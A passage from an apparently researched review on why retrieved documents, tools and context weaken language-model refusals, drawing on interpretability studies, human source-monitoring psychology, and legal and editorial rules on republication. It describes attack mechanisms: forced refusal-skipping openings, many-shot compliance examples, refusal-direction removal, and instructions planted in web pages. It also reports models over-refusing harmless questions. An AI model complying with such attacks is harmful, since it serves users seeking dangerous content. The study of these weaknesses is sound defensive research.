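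The measure counts only outright refusals. Replies that offered a safe alternative or asked a clarifying question counted as not refusing, and the judge model classified about a third of all replies as clarification. A human rater who checked 105 replies from the frontier models agreed with the automatic labels on 69%.

Gupta and Tanwisuth varied prompts, not documents, and they note that retrieved information might behave differently. Their study suggests that the order to answer could cause part of the document effect by raising c. The order can't cause the whole effect, because Nawal and colleagues gave models the same order with relevant and unrelated pages, and only the relevant pages made the answers more harmful. The evidence prompts are probably the closest to a RAG instruction, since they tell the model to answer only when the evidence supports it. These prompts had a lower d′, which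 suggests that a RAG instruction might also make models slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The first few words

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the opening can determine the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that Llama-2-7B's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

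Qi and colleagues then tested models without safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, so the right opening was enough to make these models look safe. They also compared models with and without safety training token by token, and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. If a reply had already begun harmfully, the safety-trained models often continued it.

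Ordinary training gives models little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally begin a harmful one and then refuse. When developers later reward or penalise the model's own replies, a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Documents could weaken refusal by changing how the response begins. A model told to answer from some passages might begin "According to the documents", which takes it past the words that safety training changed most. Nobody appears to have measured whether documents do this. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a later study of forced openings, found that refusal can collapse while the model's internal state still marks the request as harmful.

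In some newer models, refusal depends less on the first words of the reply. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave models conversations in which every earlier reply began with the same phrase. Llama-3.1-8B copied a neutral phrase, "Answer:", in 86.9% of its refusals. When the phrase was an offer to help, Llama copied it in 51.5% of its refusals, so it often offered to help and then declined. Gemma-4-31B almost never copied the offer when it refused, as if the refusal were determined before the first word. An opening such as "According to the documents" probably wouldn't by itself make either model comply.

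### Examples of compliance

Dai and Patel mainly asked what models learn from seeing an assistant comply. They filled the context with up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered either a harmless or a harmful request, and tested four models on 1,404 new harmful requests. If any display of helpfulness made a model more compliant, both kinds of example would have the same effect.

When the number of examples was fixed, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B complied more as the share of harmful examples rose, while gpt-oss-20b stayed robust. Adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones made Llama and Gemma refuse more, had no clear effect on OLMo, and made gpt-oss-20b very slightly more compliant.

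OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from different stages of training, so Dai and Patel could check when this behaviour appeared. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, harmless examples did make OLMo more willing to answer harmful requests. The effect disappeared after the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. A general readiness to help can evidently extend to harmful requests, and further training can stop this, at least in this model.

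An ordinary document, such as a Wikipedia passage about police pursuits, doesn't show an assistant answering anything, so the model can't be copying an example of compliance when it writes the car-chase guide. The notes in the self-evolving agents study are more like such examples, because they record how the agent completed earlier tasks. Notes on harmless tasks made all five agents in that study less safe, whereas harmless examples increased compliance in only one of Dai and Patel's four finished models, and only slightly.

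The two results are hard to reconcile. The harmless examples came from general chat, so the notes may have pushed the agents more strongly towards acting. Dai and Patel also tested the harmless examples in contexts that contained 8 to 32 harmful ones, so the harmless examples may have reduced compliance mainly by counteracting the harmful ones.

Harmful examples also had the most effect when they came immediately before the request. Moving them from the start of the context to the end raised compliance by about 13 percentage points in OLMo, 19 in Llama and 35 in Gemma. RAG templates often put the documents directly before the question, as An and colleagues did. If ordinary documents show the same pattern, putting other text between them and the question might reduce their effect.

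### Refusing questions that have no answer

If documents weaken refusal in general, they should also do so when harm isn't at issue. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests models on questions that have no valid answer, for example because they rest on a false premise, so the right response is to say so. Depending on the model, search overturned 20.4% to 67.3% of the refusals that had been correct without it and fixed only 4.2% to 16.9% of the failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly declined 31.6% of the questions without search and 17.0% with it.

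The questions weren't dangerous, so neither permission nor publication can explain this. The models may have mistaken the search results for an answer, whereas a model can answer a harmful request without making that mistake. Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety also look different inside models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared them in six models. At every layer, the models' internal states were less alike for the two kinds of refused question than for matched control questions. Search could therefore affect one kind of refusal without affecting the other.

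### Harm and refusal inside the model

Refusal rates can't show whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, offers a way to find out.

A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Some directions in that space correspond to concepts, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified one for refusal. Removing this direction from a model's internal states largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

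Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that this direction mostly doesn't represent harmfulness, although many researchers had thought it did. They compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, after the standard markers that end the user's turn. Harmful requests clustered together at the first position even if the model answered them, while at the second, requests clustered according to whether the model refused.

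Clusters alone could mislead, because a model that answers a harmful request might have stopped representing it as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore added each direction to the model's activations on harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no, even though that direction makes a model refuse. The model can thus represent a request's harmfulness separately from whether it will refuse.

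A researcher could run the same test with documents by measuring both signals for a set of requests, then adding documents and measuring again. If only the refusal signal fell, that would suggest the documents simply weaken refusal. If the harm signal fell too, the documents would have led the model to see the requests as less harmful, as it might if it thought the subject was already public.

The test is better at distinguishing plain weakening from reinterpretation than from implied authorization. A model that took a request to be harmful but authorized would keep its harm signal and lose its refusal signal, as it would under plain weakening. Distinguishing the two would still require varying who supplied the document.

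No published study appears to have run this test with documents in context. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless questions in a RAG system from 53.4% to 4.3% by shifting the model's internal states towards those for questions it had answered. But the method averages over all tokens and uses a single direction, so it can't show whether the harmful passages changed the harm signal or only the refusal signal.

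Rodríguez and colleagues came closest to testing this, though with tools instead of documents. When tools were present, harmful requests remained easy to identify from the models' internal states, but the harm signal had to be considerably stronger before the models refused. This would be expected if refusal were simply weaker. However, in all seven models that allowed the comparison, partly different sets of neurons contributed to the harm signal with and without tools, so the tools did more than weaken a single refusal mechanism.

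Documents may not affect refusal in the same way as tools. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that different attacks on safety training lower the harm signal, the refusal signal or both. They also found that a model can recognise harm while writing an answer even if it missed the harm in the request. A test with documents should therefore measure both signals while the model writes its answer as well as before it starts.

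The position of the documents would matter for the test. If they come before the request, the model has already processed them when it reaches the end of the request, so a harmful passage might raise the harm signal there whatever the user asked. If the documents come after the request, they can't change how the model processed it, because these models process text from left to right. Any loss of refusal would then have to arise later.

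Zhang and colleagues used this arrangement with blank images. Placing an image after the request clearly moved the refusal threshold in 14 of 19 model settings. In three of the five models they examined, the refusal signal also moved in the same direction as refusal before the model wrote its first word. They didn't measure the harm signal, so the image might still have changed how the models assessed the request.

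The answer would affect what developers should do. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues that a model that still represents the harm needs a better link between that signal and refusal, while a model that has lost the signal needs more or better safety data. The researchers tried to tell these two cases apart for requests written in code, but the attempt failed and they withdrew it.

### Where plain weakening falls short

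Plain weakening is the better explanation when the context contains nothing a model could sensibly take as a reason to answer. A blank image contains neither approval nor published information, yet it clearly lowered refusal in 7 of the 22 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. Plain weakening also fits the finding that web pages arguing against a harmful act still made answers to requests for it more harmful.

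But extra input doesn't reliably weaken refusal. The blank image made models stricter in 10 settings. When Zhang and colleagues added neutral filler text instead, the threshold moved towards refusing in 14 of the 22 settings, though often only slightly. The largest shifts were towards refusing in Gemma-3-12B and towards answering in MiMo-VL-7B.

The simplest weakening explanation, that any document lowers refusal, also conflicts with the results for irrelevant text. Unrelated web pages didn't make answers more harmful, and random documents produced the safest behaviour in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, though partly because the models were told to use only the supplied documents. A better version has to explain why a document's subject affects refusal.

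A passage on the subject may make related words and facts easier for the model to produce, making an answer more likely relative to a refusal. The model wouldn't have to infer that it has permission to answer, so the effect would occur even if the passage condemned the act. This explanation doesn't account for why harmful passages made Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmless questions more often.

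## What does research on human memory for sources add?

A model might refuse a harmless question because it reacts to a harmful passage as if the user had written it. People make similar mistakes when they remember a claim but not who made it, or repeat a friend's idea believing it is their own. Source monitoring is psychologists' term for the mental processes people use to judge where a memory or belief came from. Experiments show when these judgements fail and what improves them.

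Findings about human memory for sources apply to a model only where its mistakes have similar causes. People who misattribute a claim have often forgotten some details of where they got it, but a model that has just fetched a web page usually still has the page's address in its context, along with a marker showing that a tool returned the text.

### How people work out where a memory came from

In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the framework that most later research uses. In their account, people infer a memory's source from the memory's qualities, because it has no label that names the source. Memories of things they saw tend to be vivid and to include details of place and time, while memories of things they imagined tend to include more traces of the effort of imagining. Someone who wonders whether they locked the door may decide they did because they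 remember how cold the key was.

People make most judgements about a memory's source quickly and without conscious reflection, according to Lindsay (1994) in *Memory Source Monitoring and Eyewitness Testimony*. They can also check more slowly by reasoning from other things they know. For example, a person may realise that a colleague can't have told them some news because the colleague was away that week. People tend to do this when a mistake would be serious. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives examples of mistakes that range in seriousness from telling a joke to the person who first told it to mistaking a dream of sexual abuse for a childhood memory.

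When experimenters make people answer at different times after seeing an item, people can tell that the item is familiar before they can tell where it came from. A hurried answer therefore relies mostly on familiarity.

Another theory is that memory for the source simply fades, so errors depend on how much time has passed. *The suggestibility effect*, from the University of Bristol, contrasts this with the framework, which implies more errors when the sources are hard to tell apart. The Bristol researchers varied the delays between an event, the misleading information and the test, and concluded that memories of events don't simply fade with time. The framework is more relevant to a model, because nothing fades between reading a passage and answering, but two stretches of text in the same context can resemble each other.

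### Asking about the source

The experiment with the clearest lesson for models tested the misinformation effect: people who read misleading details after seeing an event remember the event less accurately. In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture and then gave them a description, which for some people mentioned things that weren't in the picture. One group then answered yes or no to whether they had seen each thing in the picture. Another group said where each thing had come from: the picture, the text, both or neither. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) reports that offering the source options removed the misinformation effect.

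Both groups had seen the same picture and read the same text, so the people who made mistakes on the yes/no test probably had the information they needed, but the question didn't prompt them to use it. They answered "yes" to details from the text because those details felt familiar. Of the human results, this is the closest to a model's situation, because the failure was in using source information rather than retaining it.

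However, the two tests also differed in format, with two possible answers in one and four in the other, so some of the improvement could come from having more options. Nuest raises another limit. Lindsay and Johnson gave people the misleading text immediately after the picture, whereas a real witness may testify years later. Other experiments have found that misleading information damages memory of the event itself as well as causing confusion about sources, and asking about the source can't recover a detail that the person no longer remembers.

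Asking about sources earlier can help too. In *Before Misinformation is Encountered*, Thierry, Spence and Memon had 75 children aged three to six watch science demonstrations, some live and others on video. Half of the children then had to say which source each event came from, and the rest answered memory questions that didn't mention sources. The children who practised identifying sources were less suggestible afterwards.

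### Messages from discredited sources

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues measured the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. The film had more effect after nine weeks than after five days. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect, and they usually study it by telling people that a message comes from an untrustworthy source. People discount the message at first, but later they may remember its arguments without the reason for doubting them.

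In experiments published in 1951, people could still recall a message's untrustworthy source when asked, although Hovland had first supposed that they forgot it. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the source and the message had become separated in memory, so that thinking about the subject brought back the message without its source.

The sleeper effect has often failed to replicate. In 1973, two reviewers concluded that it was so unreliable that researchers should stop looking for it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) later combined 72 sets of data, and its results suggest that small samples explain much of this unreliability. The typical experiment had only 27 people in the group that heard the discredited message, too few to detect a small effect.

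Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations over time, while agreement with discredited messages rose by 0.08. People who received no message also moved by 0.08. On average, then, discredited messages didn't become more persuasive over time, but they kept their effect better than credible ones did.

Under narrower conditions, agreement did rise. The increase was 0.25 when people were able and motivated to think about the message and learned that it was unreliable only after reading it. The warning also had to be strong enough to cancel the message's effect at first, because otherwise there was no lost agreement to recover. Results varied even under good conditions. In one 1978 experiment, agreement rose by 0.44 for a message about a four-day working week but did not rise for one about banning left turns at red lights.

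These findings suggest that a warning about a source should come before the text it applies to. This order may also suit language models, though for a different reason, because most of them process a passage before they reach a label that follows it. They can still use the label when they write the answer, so the order may matter less for them than for people.

### Other people's ideas

People also lose track of which ideas were their own. Researchers call this cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism, and most study it with a method that Brown and Murphy introduced in 1989. Group members take turns producing answers to a problem. Later, each person tries to recall only their own answers, and then to produce new ones that nobody has given. Participants claimed other people's ideas in 3 to 9% of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018).

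How often people mistake others' ideas for their own depends heavily on the task. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) describes experiments in which people took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, and the rate depended on the delay and on how deeply they had processed the words. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* found that similarity between the sources, distraction and the setting in which people tried to remember all affected the rate.

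Many laboratories have replicated the basic result, but what the errors mean is less clear. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy made people recall as many ideas as they had originally produced. Someone who remembered only three of their four answers still had to write down a fourth, and might have knowingly used another person's.

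The standard method asks people to recall their own ideas, so it also detects only the errors in which they claim someone else's. Hollins and colleagues had people work in pairs and asked some of them to recall their partner's ideas instead. People made mistakes in both tasks, but they credited their own ideas to the partner more often than they claimed the partner's. The errors therefore show that people are bad at restricting recall to one source, whichever it is, rather than that they have a general tendency to steal.

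Hollins and colleagues distinguish two causes of source errors. An idea from the wrong source may come to mind, or the person may fail to reject it before reporting it. In their last experiment, people reported every idea that came to mind and marked which ones met the instruction. Both causes contributed to the extra errors in recalling a partner's ideas. The increase in errors after a delay came entirely from failing to reject ideas from the wrong source.

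A model told to answer only from supplied documents faces a comparable task, because it must leave out what it learned in training, and models in An and colleagues' experiment sometimes failed to do so. The human results suggest checking where an answer's content came from before giving it. Asking a model to do this is easy but may not help much. Yu and colleagues got only limited gains from telling search agents to check their answers, although those checks were for safety, not sources.

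### Separating knowledge from guessing

People who don't know a source can still guess it, and some of their guesses will be right. Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, devised a way to separate the two. Suppose people study items from two sources, A and B. They then see those items mixed with new ones and answer "A", "B" or "new" to each. The model uses five probabilities:

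- D is the chance that a person recognises an item they studied.
- d is the chance that, having recognised it, they also know its source.
- a is the chance that they guess A for an item they recognise but can't place.
- b is the chance that they guess an unrecognised item is old.
- g is the chance that they then guess it came from A.

A person can arrive at the answer "A" for an item that really came from A in three ways, so

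P("A" given A) = Dd + D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

The table works this out for D = 0.9, d = 0.5, a = g = 0.5 and b = 0.2.

| What happens | Term | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person recognises the item and knows its source | Dd | 0.450 |
| The person recognises the item and guesses its source correctly | D(1 − d)a | 0.225 |
| The person doesn't recognise the item but guesses that it is old and came from A | (1 − D)bg | 0.010 |
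| Total | | 0.685 |

The person gives the right source for 68.5% of items but knows it for only 45%. They call 92% of the A items old and name the right source for 74% of those, so counting only the items called old makes their source memory look even better. Someone who recognised items equally well but never knew a source would still get the source right for 46% of all A items by guessing.

Bias can inflate the result further. If the same person guesses A four times out of five when they recognise an item but can't place it (a = 0.8), their score rises to 82% on A items and falls to 55% on B items. A tester who used only A items would think the person knew the sources well, even though d is still 0.5.

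People call 20% of the new items old, so b, the chance of guessing "old", is 0.2. They call 8% of the studied items new. This figure equals (1 − D)(1 − b), so D, the chance of recognising a studied item, is 0.9. In the unbiased case, they answer "A" to 68.5% of A items and 23.5% of B items. In the biased case, the figures are 82% and 37%. The difference is 45 points in both cases and equals Dd, so d, the chance of remembering the source of a recognised item, is 0.5 in both. This calculation assumes that people are equally good at recognising items from either source and at remembering which source they came from.

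People often show this kind of bias. Hollins and colleagues describe how people who falsely recognise a new item tend to credit it to someone else. If A stands for the person's own ideas, that tendency is a g below 0.5. In groups, guessing "someone else" is also sensible, because most of the ideas did come from other people.

Psychologists disagree about the model's assumption that a person either knows a source or has no information about it. Real memories are often partial. Kinchla criticised the model on this point and preferred signal detection theory, in which evidence varies by degree, as it does in the refusal measures d′ and c. *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring* defended the model, replying that Kinchla relied mainly on evidence from simple yes/no recognition and that source judgements are more complicated.

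The choice of model seems to matter less in practice than in theory. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compares a later threshold model with a signal detection model in five experiments that deliberately changed people's biases. In both models, the changes appeared in the estimates of bias and not of memory, as they should. Researchers still use and extend the threshold model. Tanyas, in *Modeling Latency Processes in Source Monitoring*, adds response times so that it can estimate how quickly people remember and guess.

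The arithmetic applies to any system that names sources, so it could help score a language model. A model that attributes every document to a search tool will be right about most documents in a search product, even though it hasn't distinguished one source from another.

### Labels and style in language models

Unlike human memories, a model's context has source labels. Tags mark each part as system instructions, a user's message, the model's reasoning, its reply or a tool's output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models' internal states depend on the tags or on the style of the text.

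Ye and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. They put passages of ordinary web text inside each of the five tags in turn, then trained the probes to tell which tag surrounded a passage. Since the words were identical, the probes could learn only from what the tags changed. Ordinary conversations would have been poor training data, because text with a user's tag normally also sounds like a user.

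The researchers next applied the probes to conversations in which tag and style could disagree. In a short exchange about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct. The average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as the user's.

They repeated the test on 200 real conversations and four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, this time moving users' messages into tool tags. The probes still gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from a user, and no more than 20% that it came from a tool. If the internal states followed the tags, the probes should have classed these messages as tool output.

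The probes measure something that affects behaviour. In 1,000 trials with instructions planted in web pages, an agent followed 2% of the instructions that scored lowest as user text and 70% of those that scored highest.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the models, which goes further than the probes can show. A probe trained on web text finds the features that tags change in web text. Style may activate those same features while the model also records the tag in a way the probe misses. Researchers could test this by training new probes on users' messages under correct and incorrect tags. The tags also had some effect in the existing results. In one model, moving users' messages into tool tags lowered the probe's probability of user text from 99.7% to 87.6%.

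The finding is also less alarming for encyclopedia passages than for text that imitates a user. The probes learned to tell the tags apart on neutral web text, so the tags must leave a detectable trace on text of that kind. The Wikipedia paragraphs in the car-chase experiment resemble that text and don't sound like someone making a request. A model could therefore correctly represent a Wikipedia page as tool output and still answer the harmful request that came with it.

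### Where the comparison with people holds

Forgetting explains many human source errors but few of a model's errors within a single context. If the page's address and the tool's tag are still in the context when a model mistakes a source, the model has failed to use them, as Lindsay and Johnson's participants apparently did on the yes/no test. Time and further reading don't erase these labels, but a long context may make the model less likely to use them. Ye and colleagues found that text registered less as system instructions the further it was from the start of the context, and that adding system tags made no difference.

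The comparison with forgetting is better for agents that work over long periods. An agent may read a page, save a summary and discard the original. If the summary omits the page's address or a warning that the page was unreliable, the agent loses that information, just as a person who forgets a source does. It could later treat a claim from the page as its own finding, which would resemble both the sleeper effect and unconscious plagiarism. Storing the source with each claim would prevent this.

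Training on a large collection of text doesn't leave a model with a reliable record of which page each fact came from. When a model names the source of something it learned in training, it may be inferring the source from the subject and style, much as people do.

The most promising idea to borrow from this research is to ask for the source at the moment of judgement. Before answering, a model could list which parts of its planned answer come from the user, a search or its own knowledge. In an accurate list for the car-chase guide, almost nothing would have come from Wikipedia, so the Wikipedia passages were no reason to write the guide.

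Nobody appears to have tested whether this restores refusals. The nearest evidence is that harmful translations became much rarer when Chu and colleagues requested a safety check before translation. But that check was about harm, and a question about sources might have a much smaller effect. The question would also probably work differently than it does in people, because once a model has written a statement about sources, the rest of its answer depends partly on that statement. A wrong statement could mislead the model as easily as a right one could help, and the role confusion results give some reason to expect wrong statements when a document is written in a user's style.

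Correctly naming the source would also help a model less than it helped the people in these experiments. They were asked whether a detail came from the picture, or whether an idea was their own, so knowing the source gave them the answer. A model that correctly identifies a passage as coming from Wikipedia still has to decide whether that source makes the passage acceptable to repeat, and whether it justifies adding anything. If the model treats publication as permission, naming a respectable source might even make it more willing to answer.

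## When do editors and courts allow republication?

Journalists, judges, scientists and translators have long had to decide whether to repeat what someone else has published. They disagree about much, but few accept that material is safe to repeat merely because it is already public.

### Repeating an accusation

American defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives an example in which Don writes that Teresa alleges Paul committed armed robbery. Teresa did allege it, so Don's sentence is true. But if her accusation is false, Paul can often sue Don and win.

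Under this "republication rule", naming Teresa as the source doesn't protect Don, because a court looks at whether the accusation is true, not only at whether she made it. A Louisiana court summed up the rule as "talebearers are as bad as talemakers". Most American jurisdictions have some form of it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

Judges justify the rule with the legal fiction that a person who repeats a defamatory statement adopts it as their own, as Judge Ervin explained in a 1988 appeals court opinion. A more obvious, practical reason is that a newspaper can carry an accusation to far more people than the accuser could, and Paul's reputation suffers with each new group of readers, no matter who they think started the story.

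Don is liable only if he was also at fault, so not every honest mistake makes him liable. If Paul is a public figure, repeating the accusation despite seriously doubting it is enough to put Don at fault, according to an earlier Volokh Conspiracy post.

The main exception is the fair report privilege, which lets people publish accounts of public proceedings and official reports even when those contain defamatory statements. Without it, a newspaper could hardly cover a trial. The privilege depends on where the statement came from and whether readers can tell. In a case cited in *Helinski v. Rosenberg*, a magazine lost the privilege for an article about safety at Washington's National Airport because the article didn't present the damaging statement as coming from an official report. Ervin's court refused to extend the privilege to newspapers that had repeated a foreign government's statement.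 So attribution doesn't remove responsibility for repeating an accusation, but a publisher who leaves it out can lose a defence.

A second exception, neutral reportage, comes from a dispute over the National Audubon Society's annual bird count. In 1972, the editor of the society's journal wrote that supporters of the insecticide DDT were misusing the count, and that any "scientist" who cited it as proof that birds were thriving was either "being paid to lie" or repeating something he knew little about. A *New York Times* reporter asked whom he meant and got five names. The reporter reached three of the five, who denied the charge, and the newspaper printed both the accusation and their denials. Three of the scientists sued, and a jury awarded them $61,000 in total.

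In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society, Inc.* (1977), the appeals court threw out a libel award. Judge Kaufman held that when a responsible, prominent organisation makes serious charges against a public figure, the press may report them accurately and disinterestedly, even if the reporter doubts them. He explained, "What is newsworthy about such accusations is that they were made." A publisher that endorses the charges, or distorts them to launch its own attack, loses this protection.

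Other courts haven't widely adopted the privilege, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Neutral Report Privilege*. Where it doesn't apply, a newspaper may be liable for repeating a false accusation even if it told readers that it didn't believe the accusation. The Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine MIA* adds that sharing doubts with readers, as good journalism would require, increases a newspaper's legal risk because the doubts are evidence of fault. Critics of neutral reportage, however, worry that protecting reporters who quote accurately gives them less reason to find out whether an accusation is true.

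A publisher can also republish its own work by changing it. The time limit for a defamation claim normally runs from the first publication, however many people read the article later. The New Jersey Supreme Court applied this rule to internet articles, but held that a material and substantive change to the defamatory content makes the article a new publication and restarts the time limit.

Defamation law is an imperfect guide to dangerous information because it deals with harm from false statements, while weapon instructions are dangerous when they are correct. An editor can protect an accused person by checking the accusation before repeating it, but checking and correcting a weapon design makes it more useful to an attacker.

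### Scattered records and compiled ones

Privacy law deals with true information. The argument that such information has already been published reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The case concerned the FBI's "rap sheets", which listed the arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms of more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee requested Charles Medico's sheet under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. According to a state crime commission, organised crime figures dominated his family's company.

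The requesters asked only for matters of public record. They argued that because the events had already been disclosed, Medico's privacy interest in keeping the FBI's summary secret was close to zero. The Court called this a "cramped notion of personal privacy" and ruled that the FBI could withhold the summary.

The Court's main reason was that compiling the facts makes them easier to find. Someone could in principle find the same facts by searching courthouse files, county archives and police stations all over the country, but few people would. The government called this the "practical obscurity" of the records, and a single computerised summary removes it. The Court also pointed out that nobody would need the Act to get the summaries if they were freely available. Congress had limited who could receive rap sheets, and 47 states restricted access to similar summaries even though the individual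 events were public.

An earlier case about the Air Force Academy shows that repeating old information can cause new harm. The Academy had posted summaries of disciplinary cases on 40 noticeboards, usually without names. When law students later asked for copies, the Supreme Court recognised that releasing them could still hurt a former cadet, because colleagues who had seen the summaries might have forgotten whom they described or never worked it out.

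The 1989 ruling concerned what the government has to release, not what a newspaper may print. The Court cited *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn*, an earlier decision that the Constitution doesn't let a state punish the press for publishing a dead rape victim's name taken from public records. A publisher may therefore have a right to print a fact from a courthouse file even if the government has no duty to collect such facts and release them.

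The Court also asked whether releasing the rap sheet would show how a government agency does its job, regardless of who wanted it or why. A private citizen's criminal history usually doesn't show that. One lower court judge had worried that the opposite rule would force federal agencies to give anyone, for any purpose, the birth certificates, divorce decrees and mortgage details they hold on millions of people, all nominally public somewhere.

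### The hydrogen bomb article

Ten years earlier, in 1979, a trial judge had applied similar reasoning to a magazine. *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland said he had taken everything from unclassified sources. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that even public information can become dangerous when someone compiles it.

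In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Warren blocked publication of Morland's article on March 26. He wasn't persuaded that all of its contents were public, and found concepts in it that he could not find elsewhere. But he also gave reasons that would apply to public material. Morland had needed expertise to pick out the relevant information and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses, and the finished article would spare its readers that work. Warren thought it might help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys", though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base.

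He described a mistake French physicists made in the 1930s to show how much an unproductive line of research can delay progress. They overlooked a step in the nuclear chain reaction that now seems elementary, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

Warren also accepted that the public should debate nuclear weapons, but he saw "no plausible reason" why it needed the details of bomb construction to do so. Scientists who opposed the ban said in an affidavit, quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, that the basic secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript. The article would have lost little without those lines, but the scientists argued that competent colleagues abroad could probably work them out for themselves.

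Finally, Warren compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct his ruling. Nobody could correct the mistake of allowing the article if it led to nuclear war.

The magazine returned to court in June with evidence that the information was already public. Two weapons reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years after a declassification error, and newspapers and magazines had since printed versions of the key ideas. Warren still refused to lift the ban. He couldn't tell whether foreign scientists had seen the library copies, and he found the press articles vague and speculative, whereas Morland's was accurate, detailed and complete. He also quoted an earlier court's observation that readers discount rumours from uncertain sources but would believe an official in a position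 to know. A trustworthy source can therefore make dangerous information more harmful to repeat, because readers learn from it which of many public guesses is right.

The ban still failed. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists at a national laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also disclosed the secret. The government gave up, an appeals court cancelled the injunction, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the restraint lasted six months and nineteen days.

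No higher court approved Warren's reasoning, so it carries little legal weight, though the Supreme Court later made the same point about compilation in a case about rap sheets. Warren's case also prompted some of the publicity it was meant to prevent, since it led the *Milwaukee Sentinel* to write about the bomb's design.

### What editors ask

Editors usually have a legal right to publish and must decide whether to use it. In its code of ethics, the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells its members that "legal access to information differs from an ethical justification to publish" and asks them to consider the reach and permanence of what they publish (SPJ, 2014). It also tells them to verify information themselves, use original sources where possible, and avoid pandering to lurid curiosity "even if others do", so a competitor's decision to print something doesn't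 justify republishing it.

*Ebola in America*, a page from SPJ's ethics blog, discusses a reporter who posted a police citation showing a home address. Anyone who asked the police might have been able to get the citation, but posting it showed the address to all of the reporter's followers.

SPJ replaced the 2014 code in October 2026, with 93% of voting members in favour. According to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026), the new code keeps the four main principles, including minimising harm. The revisions cover verification, openness about sources, machine-generated content, and how to treat harmful or hateful material. Like its predecessors, the code is voluntary.

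Section 3 of the BBC's editorial guidelines, on accuracy, tells staff to be cautious with material from third parties, including other news providers, and to take account of the source's reputation. Staff should normally rely on a news agency's report only if a BBC journalist can substantiate it or the agency is reputable. A good reputation can therefore replace some of the checking that a report is true, but it isn't evidence that publishing the report is harmless.

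In an earlier edition of its rules, the BBC asked staff to consider how re-using a picture from social media before "a much wider audience" might affect the people in it and their families, particularly if they were grieving (quoted in *New BBC guidelines incorporate social media, user-generated content*). A picture that a few hundred people might see on a public page could reach millions on the news.

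Reporting on suicide has stricter conventions. The World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe the method, because vulnerable readers may imitate it. A reporter can still cover the death, its circumstances and where to find help. The risk remains when another outlet has already printed the method, because each further report may reach someone who missed the first.

Attackers' manifestos are harder to judge, because an editor may have a good reason to print one. After the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand's censor banned the gunman's manifesto, and the country's main news organisations agreed to limit their coverage of any white supremacist statements at his trial. The gunman had written the manifesto to be spread, so publishing it would have helped him. In 1995, however, *The Washington Post* printed the Unabomber's manifesto after the FBI and the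 attorney general recommended it. The bomber also wanted his manifesto published, but his brother recognised the writing, which led to the arrest.

### Scientists and translators

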